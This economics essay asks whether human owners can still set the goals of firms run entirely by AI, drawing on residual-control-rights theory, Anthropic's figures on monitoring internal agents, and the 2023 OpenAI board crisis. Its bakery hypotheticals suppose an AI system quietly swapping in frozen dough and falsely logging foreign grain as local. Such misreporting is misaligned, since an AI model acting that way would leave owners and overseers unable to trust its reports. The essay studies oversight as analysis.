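# Ownership and residual control rights in automated firms: whether human owners still set the goals

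## Owners, boards and managers, and what a fully automated firm changes

An automated firm is a firm in which AI systems make every operational decision, including what to buy, what to charge, which customer to supply first and when to repair a machine. People may still own such a firm and appoint the people accountable for it. Writers on the economics of AI disagree about how much the owners could then decide.

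On one view, human owners would remain in charge of a fully automated firm. Competition may well push firms to automate everything, because a firm that waits for a person to approve each order loses business to rivals that do not wait. But shareholders have always left the daily running of companies to others, while keeping the power to decide what the company is for and to remove whoever runs it badly. On this view, they would keep that power when software replaces the hired managers. The opposing view is that people may keep legal ownership but lose control. Investors already know far less about a company than its managers do, and systems quicker and better informed than any manager would widen that gap until ownership is only nominal.

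Both sides can agree that the owners might become very rich. The residual claim is the right to whatever income is left after everyone else has been paid. A person can hold it without any control, just as a saver in a pension fund gains when companies prosper but directs none of them. A rising dividend is therefore not evidence that the owners set the firm's goals.

### The layers of a company

Most sizeable businesses are companies, and a company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. The company owns the ovens and delivery vans, signs the leases and owes the debts. Shareholders own shares in the company, so even someone with half the shares would be taking the company's property if they took an oven home.

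Shareholders are at the top of the usual company diagram but make few decisions. They elect the directors, can generally remove them, and vote on a few major matters such as a merger or a change to the company's constitution. The directors, who together form the board, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and big purchases, and decide how much profit to pay out and how much to keep in the business, though in some countries shareholders vote on that too. Managers use the budget to make decisions about hiring, prices, suppliers and opening hours. Staff do the work and make many decisions along the way, such as whether a tray of loaves is good enough to sell. These arrangements vary by country and type of firm. In large German companies, employees elect part of a supervisory board, while in a small family firm one person may be majority shareholder, director, manager and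 cashier.

"Owning a business" can refer to several positions, which different people may hold. Owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used wherever contract and law leave the matter open. Economists call this the residual control right, and Oliver Hart (2017) equates it with ownership in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his published Nobel lecture. In a company, the right belongs to the company and the board exercises it, so shareholders have it only indirectly, through their votes.

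A share of the profit does not carry residual control rights. Hart gives the example of a coal mine that needs money to expand and offers an investor part of its future earnings. No contract can list every decision the mine's manager will make afterwards. She may pay herself a large salary, reinvest the earnings when the investor wants a dividend, follow a strategy he dislikes, or stay in her job when someone else would do it better. With enough votes, he can limit her pay or replace her. The manager runs the operations and may own no part of the mine.

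People bargain over control and income separately. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that voting and control rights in venture capital contracts often depended on measured performance. Investors obtained full control if the start-up did poorly and gave up most of their control rights to the founder if it did very well.

### What automation removes, and how far it has gone

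In an automated firm, shareholders still vote and directors may still meet, but no people remain in the two layers below them. Those people passed the owners' wishes down and news up. In a conventional firm, a branch manager may object to a foolish-seeming instruction, a bookkeeper may notice invoices that do not add up, and either may resign. These objections, discoveries and resignations cost owners money but also keep them informed.

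Managers also have their own interests. Hart, summarising a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, mentions the satisfaction of pursuing a vision for the company, the enjoyment of being chief executive, and the pay that comes with a powerful post. Replacing managers with software might rid owners of these rival interests, which is much of the reason to think automation would strengthen their position. But owners might also lose the only people who could explain to them what the firm was doing. Instead of dismissing a manager, an owner would give the AI system new instructions or install a different one. Whether a board could do that in practice depends on who controls the model and whether anyone else could keep the business running in the meantime.

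By late 2026 firms were only partly automated, apart from a few small shops that AI developers had let agents run as experiments. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is level 4 on Anthropic's scale; level 5 means working with no human in the loop, and Anthropic put none of the work it measured at that level. The company was rating itself, and it acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads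 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks. It found in November that human researchers remained in control and gained most of their speed from using AI as an assistant, with some signs of a larger autonomous role soon, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. For business in general, *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people in May and June about AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out several steps of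 a workflow on their own. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said that theirs was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier; at smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The share did not exceed 12% in any single business function. These are respondents' own reports, and a firm can scale agents while its staff still make nearly all the decisions.

### What it takes to set a firm's goals

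An owner sets a firm's goals if the firm acts on the ends the owner chooses, the owner can tell whether it does, and the owner can change those ends later. This definition is stricter than "in charge," which is too vague to settle the dispute. A nominal owner holds legal title but cannot set the firm's goals in this sense.

Suppose a family owns a chain of twelve bakeries and has an AI system run them. The family wants the bread baked on the premises each morning, from grain grown in the county, and accepts a lower profit to get this.

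Suppose the system also has a cost target, and resolves the conflict between its goals by sending frozen dough to five of the branches. The monthly report lists the deliveries, so the family knows. It can issue a clearer instruction or change systems, but for now the firm is not doing what the family chose.

Or suppose that every branch bakes on the premises and the grain really is local, but the family cannot find out where the grain comes from. The only record is a ledger that the system itself keeps, and nobody left in the firm knows the farmers. If the system had bought cheaper grain from abroad and entered it as local, the ledger would look the same. The family could still change its instructions tomorrow, but it is relying on luck for them to be followed.

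In a last version, the bakeries do what the family asked, and an inspector the family trusts confirms this every year. Then the parents die, and their daughters want to turn half the branches into cafés. They cannot, because their parents signed a contract under which nobody may change the system's instructions for thirty years. The daughters own the same shares and can see exactly what the firm is doing, but they cannot set its goals as their parents did.

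Conduct "follows" a choice only if it would have been different had the choice been different. If baking on the premises happened to be the cheapest method, a system that only minimized cost would have adopted it whatever the family wanted. An owner who only ever asks for what the system would do anyway cannot tell from the results whether it would have followed a different choice.

The frozen dough also shows how blurred the line is between running a firm and choosing its goals. Buying dough is formally an operational decision, but it also settles what sort of bakery the family owns. A system that makes every operational decision will make some of this kind, perhaps without anyone having marked them as important.

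Firms run by people fall short of these conditions too. Managers pursue pet projects and write flattering reports, and a long lease or a heavy debt can bind the next generation as firmly as any software contract. It is therefore more useful to compare the automated chain with the same chain run by twelve human branch managers, and the difference will be one of degree. The conditions also concern the owners' ability, whether or not they use it, so a family that could read an honest report but never opens it still counts as able to tell what its firm is doing.

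As a firm makes more decisions, it gets harder for its owners to tell whether those decisions serve their goals. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. An automatic monitor checked actions before the agents carried them out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The monitoring also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 went to a person. People supervise the agents in other ways too, since the researchers who set the tasks see the results. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the monitoring is meant to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. That is different from checking whether a month of research served the ends that shareholders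 would have chosen, and shareholders, unlike staff, see only what the company decides to disclose.

### Whose ends

Even if an automated firm met all three conditions, it would still be unclear which people had set its goals. "Human ends" may mean the ends of one controlling founder, of many shareholders, or of people at large, and a firm can serve one of these while working against another.

Suppose the founder of a bakery chain holds 60% of the votes and decides to close the branches in two villages. The automated system that runs the firm closes them promptly and reports that it has done so, and she could reopen them next year. She has fully set the firm's goals. Her cousins, who hold the other 40% and wanted to keep the branches, have not, and the villagers who now drive ten miles for bread never had a vote. The founder's control of the firm therefore doesn't show that people in general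 are still in charge, and automation may widen the gap between the two. A founder with human staff has to find people willing to carry out an order, and some refuse or talk to a newspaper. With an obedient system, she could do things to the villagers that her staff would once have made difficult.

When a firm has many shareholders, they may disagree, a problem Hart studied in his early research. He notes that maximising profit or market value makes sense for a firm in an idealised economy with perfect competition and complete markets, where people can trade against every risk in advance. Without complete markets, it is no longer obvious what should replace that goal, or what happens if the shareholders want different things. Hart and Sanford Grossman worked on the question in the summer of 1976, then left it because they judged the conflict between managers and shareholders to be more important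 in practice. In a firm without human managers, disagreement among shareholders might become the more important conflict. It would not if the AI system had taken the managers' place and had aims that differed from those of every shareholder, and the two sides of the dispute disagree about that possibility.

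## Residual control rights in incomplete-contracts theory

In the summer of 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Their answer, published as *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), introduced the idea of a residual control right. Hart then extended the model with John Moore, and economists often call the result property rights theory.

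### Gaps in contracts

A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every situation that could arise. Real contracts are vague and leave things out. Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher who pays a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. New information makes a second print run profitable, but the contract does not cover one, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

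A contract can grant specific rights over an asset, such as the right to the first print run, and the residual control right covers everything else. If a firm wants many rights over someone else's machine, each useful in a different situation, and finds it too expensive to list them, it can buy the machine instead.

If contracts were complete, they would settle every decision in advance, and it would not matter who owned an asset. The theory therefore depends on contracts remaining incomplete, and economists disagree about why they do. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, reports that Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry find that even a tiny drafting cost makes a vague contract the best choice, however large the deal. Rinehart adds that AI might cut this cost without making a breach any easier to prove. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is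 Less*, doubt that drafting costs are the whole explanation, because contracts often omit events that both sides could have foreseen and described.

### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart's main example is a power company that builds its plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from another mine would be very expensive. Economists call this hold-up, where one party makes an investment it cannot recover elsewhere and the other uses that dependence to extract better terms.

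The prospect of hold-up distorts investment before any hold-up occurs. A power company that expects it may build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport, or refuse to buy equipment that suits only one mine's coal. Hart gives this example without figures, but some simple ones show how it works.

Suppose the power company can spend $40 million on a boiler designed for this mine's coal, and the boiler would add $60 million to the two businesses' combined earnings. The boiler is worth building because it yields $20 million more than it costs. But no contract can describe it well enough to make the mine share the expense, so the power company has to pay for it alone, and the two sides bargain over the $60 million afterwards. Each side gets its fallback (what it could obtain if the talks broke down) plus half of whatever is left. The $40 million does not affect the bargain because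 the power company has already spent it.

If the manager owns the mine, neither side can get any of the extra 60 without the other. Both fallbacks are zero, so each side takes 30. The power company would spend 40 to receive 30, so it does not build the boiler.

If the power company owns the mine, it can dismiss the manager and hire someone else. Say that a replacement, who does not know the seams as well, would let it realise 50 of the 60. Its fallback is now 50, while the manager's is still zero. They split the remaining 10, so the power company gets 55 and builds the boiler. The manager keeps her job and gets 5. The power company's ability to dismiss her changes the bargain even though it never has to do so.

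If nobody else can work the mine, though, the power company still owns the shafts and machinery and may dismiss the manager, but without her it would get none of the 60. Its fallback is then zero, so it gets 30 and does not build the boiler. On these figures the boiler is worth building only if the fallback is above 20, so the power company gains from owning the mine only if a replacement could deliver more than a third of what the present manager can.

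Selling the mine also has a drawback, because it weakens the manager's incentive to make investments of her own. She might put 40 worth of time and effort into a better way of working the seam, which would also add 60. While she owns the mine, she could get 50 of that by selling the cheaper coal to other customers. She would end up with 55, so she makes the investment. Once she has sold the mine, she needs the new owner's permission to use her idea, so her fallback is zero. She would receive 30, so she leaves the seam as it is. The sale therefore secures the investment in the boiler but prevents the one in the mine. Grossman and Hart conclude that one side should own both businesses when its investment matters much more than the other's, and that the businesses should stay separate when both investments matter to some extent.

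Their general model puts this in a formula. Each manager chooses an investment, a, which affects a benefit, B. The benefit also depends on how the two businesses use their assets: call this q if they reach agreement and q̂ if they do not. When the two sides split the gains equally, each manager in effect chooses the investment that maximises

½ B(a, q̂) + ½ B(a, q),

although the efficient investment is the one that maximises B(a, q) alone. Half the weight falls on a breakdown that never happens. Ownership matters because it determines what q̂ would be. It can also lead the owner to invest too much, since an owner with a strong fallback has more to gain from each extra dollar of investment than is good for the two businesses together.

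### Power over assets and power over people

The power company can buy the mine but not the manager's knowledge. An owner therefore has power only to the extent that the owner can replace the people who work the asset. Grossman and Hart illustrate this with a law firm that has one lawyer and one client. If the client bought the firm, he might be no more able to get a special service from the lawyer than before.

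Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership of an asset to a single right, the right to exclude people from using it. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. In their example, a chef and a skipper work on a luxury yacht, and a tycoon is their only possible customer. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing elsewhere. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon, so he would get only 80 and does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper, so the chef splits the 240 only with the tycoon, gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

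The chef would also get 120 if he owned the yacht himself. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 to add another 240, by learning the history of the islands. If the chef is the owner, the skipper would have to split the gain three ways, so he does not invest. Both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht. The tycoon should be the owner, even though he invests nothing, because he is indispensable to both. Hart and Moore also consider the extreme case in which everyone is indispensable to every asset. Ownership then makes no difference, because no group can gain from an asset while anyone is missing.

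Lenders face the same limit. In another model by Hart and Moore, which Hart describes, a project costs 100, will return 120 and is worth nothing without its manager. Halfway through, she threatens to leave. If she and the lender have equal bargaining power, she gets her debt cut to 60, so a lender who foresees this never lends. The evidence Hart cites on how much start-ups depend on particular people is mixed. Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg find that business plans are a durable source of value, while Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws find that people matter a great deal in the early stages. Raghuram Rajan suggests that a start-up may mature by standardising its work until no individual is that important. If he is right, investors' control should become more valuable as the firm matures.

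Earlier economists had defined the firm by authority over people. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that an employer tells employees what to do, whereas independent businesses have to agree on a price. Herbert Simon modelled employment similarly in 1951, and Oliver Williamson explained integration as a way to avoid wasteful bargaining. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected that an employer cannot force employees to obey and can only dismiss those who refuse, just as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer.

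Hart and Moore accept that the sanction is the same inside and outside a firm but argue that it has more force inside. The manager of a grocery store is more likely to do what the store's owner wants than what a customer wants, because the owner controls the assets she needs to earn her living. Authority over people comes from control of the things they work with, since without slavery nobody can own people. A firm might, however, own an AI system that does their work.

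Dessein, in *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries*, thinks this account leaves out too much of what firms do. It has no management or head office, only a buyer and a seller who trade, and residual control rights serve only as threats in their bargaining. He proposes models closer to Coase's view. In one, a manager can only make requests, because no contract can enforce orders. An independent supplier bears its own costs, so it may resist a costly request that would help the business as a whole. An employee complies because they have little stake in those costs. The owner gains this compliance partly by giving up the supplier's stronger incentive to cut costs.

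### What the model assumes about the owner

The owner's 55 in the boiler example depends on Grossman and Hart's assumption that both managers have the same information. Each sees what the other has invested, and when an unforeseen problem arises, both know what it is and what could be done about it. A power company that could not tell high-ash coal from low-ash coal would not know what to ask for. Other theories of authority address owners who lack information.

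They also assume that bargaining costs nothing and always ends in the arrangement that is best for the two sides together, so neither side runs out of money or walks away from a good deal in anger. A footnote in the 1986 paper states that carrying out the owner's choice takes no special skill and that, with many subordinates available, none can refuse the owner's wishes or argue about terms. Obedience is therefore an assumption of the basic model, though the authors relax it, as the example of the lawyer shows.

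Finally, the theory depends on courts enforcing title, but it includes no account of what keeps them doing so. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce whatever control structure they have agreed on, and they rule out secret transfers of assets. Grossman and Hart say that an owner has all the rights to use a machine that the owner has not given away and that "the government or some other party has not taken by force", so seized rights no longer count as part of ownership.

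### Whether a cleverer contract could replace ownership

Maskin and Tirole (1999) made the best-known criticism of the theory in *Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts*. They argue that its assumptions are inconsistent, because people rational enough to foresee hold-up and calculate its cost should also be able to write a contract that prevents it. In their view, the cost of describing future events need not prevent an optimal contract. The two sides of a mining contract may be unable to say what will happen at the mine in ten years, but they can foresee how much they might gain or lose and write the contract in those terms.

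Hart shows how this would work at the mine. In a simple version, the power company has the right to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in any renegotiation. It would then get the whole 60 and build the boiler without owning the mine. But the manager would gain nothing from her better method, so she needs some protection too. Owning the mine would protect her, because she could sell cheaper coal elsewhere. A payment based on her true costs would protect her equally well, but only the two parties can observe those costs, and a court cannot.

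Maskin and Tirole's answer is to write a game into the contract. The manager announces her cost of supplying coal and is paid more for a higher announcement. If she says 16 when the true figure is 10, the power company can challenge her and claim that it is 10. She then pays a large fine to a third party and is offered the chance to supply at 13, halfway between the two figures. If her cost is 10, she makes 3 by accepting, which proves that she lied, and the power company collects the fine. If her cost really is 16, she would lose 3 on the deal, so she refuses, and the power company pays a fine for the false challenge. The manager therefore tells the truth, and the power company never challenges her. She gets the same reward for cutting costs as she would from owning the mine, so ownership isn't needed for that purpose.

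Maskin and Tirole state conditions under which their result holds and give examples where those conditions fail, though they think most models in the literature meet them. Maskin, in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, repeats that the impossibility of describing events can matter when the conditions fail. The objection also doesn't imply that ownership is pointless. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, argues that economists may be able to explain authority and ownership without assuming incomplete contracts. Ownership would then matter, as Grossman and Hart claimed, but for a different reason.

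Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. According to Hart, the model restores the role of ownership if both sides are risk-neutral, no third party can take part, and the two sides can always renegotiate afterwards. He calls these assumptions strong and is not very comfortable with them. He has more confidence in a practical observation, that eighteen years later he knew of no contract that used such a game. He thinks judges' refusal to enforce these games is not enough to explain this, because there are many smart judges and they would eventually have learned to enforce them. He also cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues showing that the games can fail when the two sides know even slightly different things.

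Hart's conclusion that people are not fully rational led him to a different theory. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008), a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. Someone who gets less than that "shades", or performs poorly without breaking the contract. Suppose a buyer values an item at 20 and the seller's cost is usually 10 but sometimes 16. If the contract fixes the price at 10, they cannot trade when the cost is 16. If it lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16, they can always trade. But when the cost is 10 and the buyer pays 10, the seller feels cheated of the 6 she might have had. If her shading costs the buyer half of that, he makes 7 instead of 10. On these figures, the fixed price is better for the buyer unless the high cost occurs more than three times in seven.

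Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea on students who played buyers and sellers. Two sellers competed for each buyer's contract, which drove the price down to about 10. Shading cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot. Sellers shaded a good deal under flexible contracts and rarely under fixed ones, even though the fixed price left them with almost nothing. Buyers often chose the fixed price and earned more from it. Sellers who cared only about money would never have shaded, and buyers facing them would always have chosen the flexible contract. Sellers seem to have accepted a price set by open competition and resented one that the buyer picked afterwards.

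Ownership still matters in this later theory, but for different reasons. Bargaining can now fail, leaving the two sides with their fallbacks, and ownership also affects how much each side feels it deserves. Using a residual control right now has a drawback too, because workers may do worse work if they think the owner's decision is unreasonable. Hart claims only "partial success" for the whole programme. He says that there is still no tractable, widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts, and that there may never be one.

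### Evidence that ownership affects investment

The evidence is stronger for the general idea than for its details. Grossman and Hart look at American insurance, where either the insurance company or the agent who sells the policies can own the important asset, the list of clients. Their model implies that the agent should own the list when renewals depend heavily on the agent's efforts. Property and casualty policies tend to be short and need frequent renewal, and agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of the premiums. In life insurance, where most policies last longer, the figure was about 12%. This pattern fits the model, but Howard Marvel had already offered another explanation, arguing that companies restrict their agents to protect what they spend on advertising.

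Hart cites work by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard on trucking, and by Woodruff, to support the claim that ownership affects investments that contracts cannot cover. He also describes his own study of prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Governments' contracts with private prison companies specify food, hygiene and education in detail but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff. A company can use its residual control rights to save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, and Hart, Shleifer and Vishny cite some evidence that private prisons are more violent. If the government owned the prison, it could forbid such hiring.

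Dessein lists more studies with similar findings, including research on franchising, but he warns against reading too much into them. The rule that the party with the most important investment should own the asset can depend on subtle details of the model. In his view, the only general insight is that ownership affects investment.

### What the theory was built to explain

Grossman and Hart wanted to explain where one firm ends and another begins, and how that boundary affects what people invest, not whether a firm does what its owner wants. In their 1986 model, ownership can change who gains without changing what the firm does. Suppose low-ash coal costs 10 more to mine and saves the power plant 30. If the mine's manager owns it, the power company pays her 20 extra for low-ash coal. If the power company owns the mine, it orders low-ash coal and bears the 10 itself. If low-ash coal instead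 cost 30 more and saved 10, the plant would burn high-ash coal whoever owned the mine.

This follows from the assumption of efficient bargaining. The model treats an owner's wishes as one party's benefit, measured in money. If fulfilling them would cost someone else more than it is worth to the owner, the other party pays the owner to give way. The owner is better off but does not get the outcome he or she originally wanted. Grossman and Hart note that when bargaining is costly or one side knows more than the other, ownership can affect what happens as well as who gains from it. It also does so in some of Dessein's models, where owners or their managers use their residual rights to direct what people do.

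The theory also explains little about how an owner's wishes are passed down through a firm. In Grossman and Hart's model, managers receive the full return from their own firms, so no separate owner has to monitor them. For corporations, Grossman and Hart simply say that shareholders have control as a group and delegate it to the board, which they equate with management. Hart and Moore admit that their model cannot explain delegation or hierarchy. In it, an employer never has to tell an employee what to do, because the employee works it out alone.

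The theory cannot show that people with legal title to a firm must control it, because Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control". Shareholders who held every share in an automated firm but could not decide how it used its assets would not be owners in this sense, and the model does not rule this out.

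## What changes when the workforce is itself owned

The theory of residual control rights also provides the strongest argument that automation would strengthen owners. In the mine example, owning the mine gave the power company little control over a manager it could not replace. John Moore's *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1992) rests on the claim that human capital, meaning a person's skill and knowledge, is inalienable. Nobody can buy or sell it, and workers who leave take it with them.

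A firm can own an AI system, however, just as it owns an oven. It can also own the know-how that staff leave in its records. If AI systems do all the work, and one owner holds the systems, records, machines and premises, then everything the business needs is an alienable asset. That owner has the residual control right over all of it, and nobody can threaten to leave with something the firm depends on. If this argument is right, the owners of automated firms would face less resistance than owners ever have. In the boiler example, the power company got 55 of the 60 when it could replace the manager. If it owned a system that carried out its orders, it would keep all 60 because it would have nobody to share with.

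Hart and Moore give a reason why one owner might come to hold all these assets. In a variation on their yacht example, other customers can hire the yacht, and the tycoon can also add 240 by planning a year of entertaining. The galley and the hull are useless without each other. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, the tycoon has to bargain with both of them and keeps 80 of that. If the chef owns the whole yacht, the tycoon bargains only with him and keeps 120. The chef's return on his own skill rises from 120 to 240, and the skipper's stays the same. An AI system and the machines it runs may well depend on each other in the same way.

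### Turning skill into property

The argument assumes that firms can capture what their staff know, much of it unwritten. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in customer support. A worker rejects an AI assistant's draft reply and writes a better one, which grants an approved exception to a customer in hardship. The software logs both versions, and a quality team approves hers as a model answer. The firm then uses the pair to train an adapter, a small add-on to the AI model, and builds it into the next assistant. If she leaves, she still knows how to handle hardship cases, but she loses access to the assistant she helped train, and the firm keeps it.

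Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers given an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. The firm had evidently captured some of what its best workers knew. But people still answered the customers, so the study does not show that a firm can capture everything its workers know.

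Workers may also resist. Ekelhart and colleagues report that people start withholding knowledge when they expect an employer to use it against them, although someone who works through an AI assistant may have to give up the assistant to do so. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes why individuals might cooperate anyway. An expert whose intuition is about to lose its value benefits from accepting high wages to check AI output, even though the checking helps transfer that intuition to the software.

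Software that has absorbed a skill also makes that skill less scarce. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of an economy with only six coders, where each earns 1.49, about six times the 0.25 she could get by staying out of production. A firm can run as many copies of an AI agent as it wants at a computing cost of 1 each, so no copy earns a premium for being rare. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper stresses that its scenarios are not forecasts.

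### Headquarters and the local manager

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use property rights theory to model how AI could move control to the centre of a firm. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each of the three makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds on joining the others, taken over every possible order of joining. The managers can work with each other only if headquarters takes part.

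In half of the possible orders of arrival, a manager arrives before headquarters and can use only what she owns. In a sixth, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she arrives last and completes the chain, and her contribution does not depend on who owns the cafés.

Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of just hers. The autonomy parameter, α, is the share of the yield that she could achieve without headquarters, and runs from 0 to 1. Let v be what an extra unit of her investment yields when she and headquarters run her café alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of her return that depends on ownership is λv/6. If she owns her café, it is v/6 + αv/2. Central ownership therefore gives her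 the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' own incentive is always at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more valuable. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the yield alone, joint direction would have to make her investment more than 60% more productive. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, for example if headquarters' investment matters far more than the managers'.

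Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge. Each café is now worthless without what its manager knows, and she cannot transfer that knowledge. When only one manager is present, the other café cannot operate, so headquarters gains nothing from owning both. Its incentive to invest is therefore the same whoever owns the cafés, while each manager invests more if she owns hers. Local ownership is then better, however large λ is.

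AI changes this result by making local knowledge transferable. Hayek's shopkeeper might have known which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn such preferences from its sales data. Headquarters can then own a café together with the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. If there are N cafés, all alike, and it can process information about only K of them, the sufficient condition becomes

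λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 to favour central ownership if headquarters can keep track of five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten. AI strengthens the case for central ownership by raising K, the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of.

The model explains why control might move from branch managers to head office. It does not show who would exercise that control, because it treats head office as a single party, with no shareholders who know less than the executives do. It represents AI only as easier transfer of knowledge and greater processing capacity, so head office never has to secure the AI's cooperation.

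### The record so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most direct evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its head office to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

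Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures on market concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. This evidence is weaker, because a company can gain market share without taking decisions away from its branch managers, and much of the change came before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only that the trends are consistent with their model, and they leave for further research whether firms that adopt AI centralise more decisions.

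Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that favour decentralisation. People may keep an advantage in physical and social skills, and in rare cases that have left little data. Distance also matters, since a signal takes minutes to reach Mars and a rover there has to decide for itself. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licensing can prevent centralisation, and people may simply prefer a human judge or pilot. They expect such cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

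Contracts between machines will be incomplete too, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that AI agents spread across a business may need residual control rights of their own to deal with unforeseen events. An owner who granted such rights would no longer hold all the residual control rights in the firm, even while owning all its assets.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The argument starts from the claim that staff can resist owners because they can leave and take their skills with them. A well-known test of this claim came at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, as it was entitled to do. By the end of that day the company's president, Greg Brockman, and three senior researchers had resigned, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft then announced that it had hired all five. Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff were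 signing a letter calling on the board to resign and reinstate Altman.

Reports differ on how many OpenAI employees signed the letter threatening to resign, probably in part because people were still signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) gives around 500 at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, out of roughly 770 employees. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gives at least 725, or 94%. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the highest figure, 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, or 97%. The threat was softer than some headlines implied, since the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" (quoted in Personnel Today, 2023).

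The remaining directors held out at first. By 22 November, five days after his dismissal, Altman was writing publicly about a new board. OpenAI formally reinstated him on 29 November, with an initial board of three (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*).

The board had the formal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, as the argument about staff would predict. The Irish Times reports that investors also tried to force the directors out, and Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave more convincing. One director, Ilya Sutskever, publicly regretted his part in the board's actions, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2023), and signed the letter himself. Nobody knows how many employees would really have left. The directors also sat on the board of a non-profit and did not represent the investors, so the episode shows staff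 and investors defeating the holders of a formal right, which is not quite the same as staff defeating owners.

*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) gives another example besides OpenAI. When institutional investors tried to cut the pay of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, he left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The paper also cites Amar Bhide's finding that 71% of the firms on a list of young, fast-growing American companies were founded by people who exploited an opportunity created by their previous employer.

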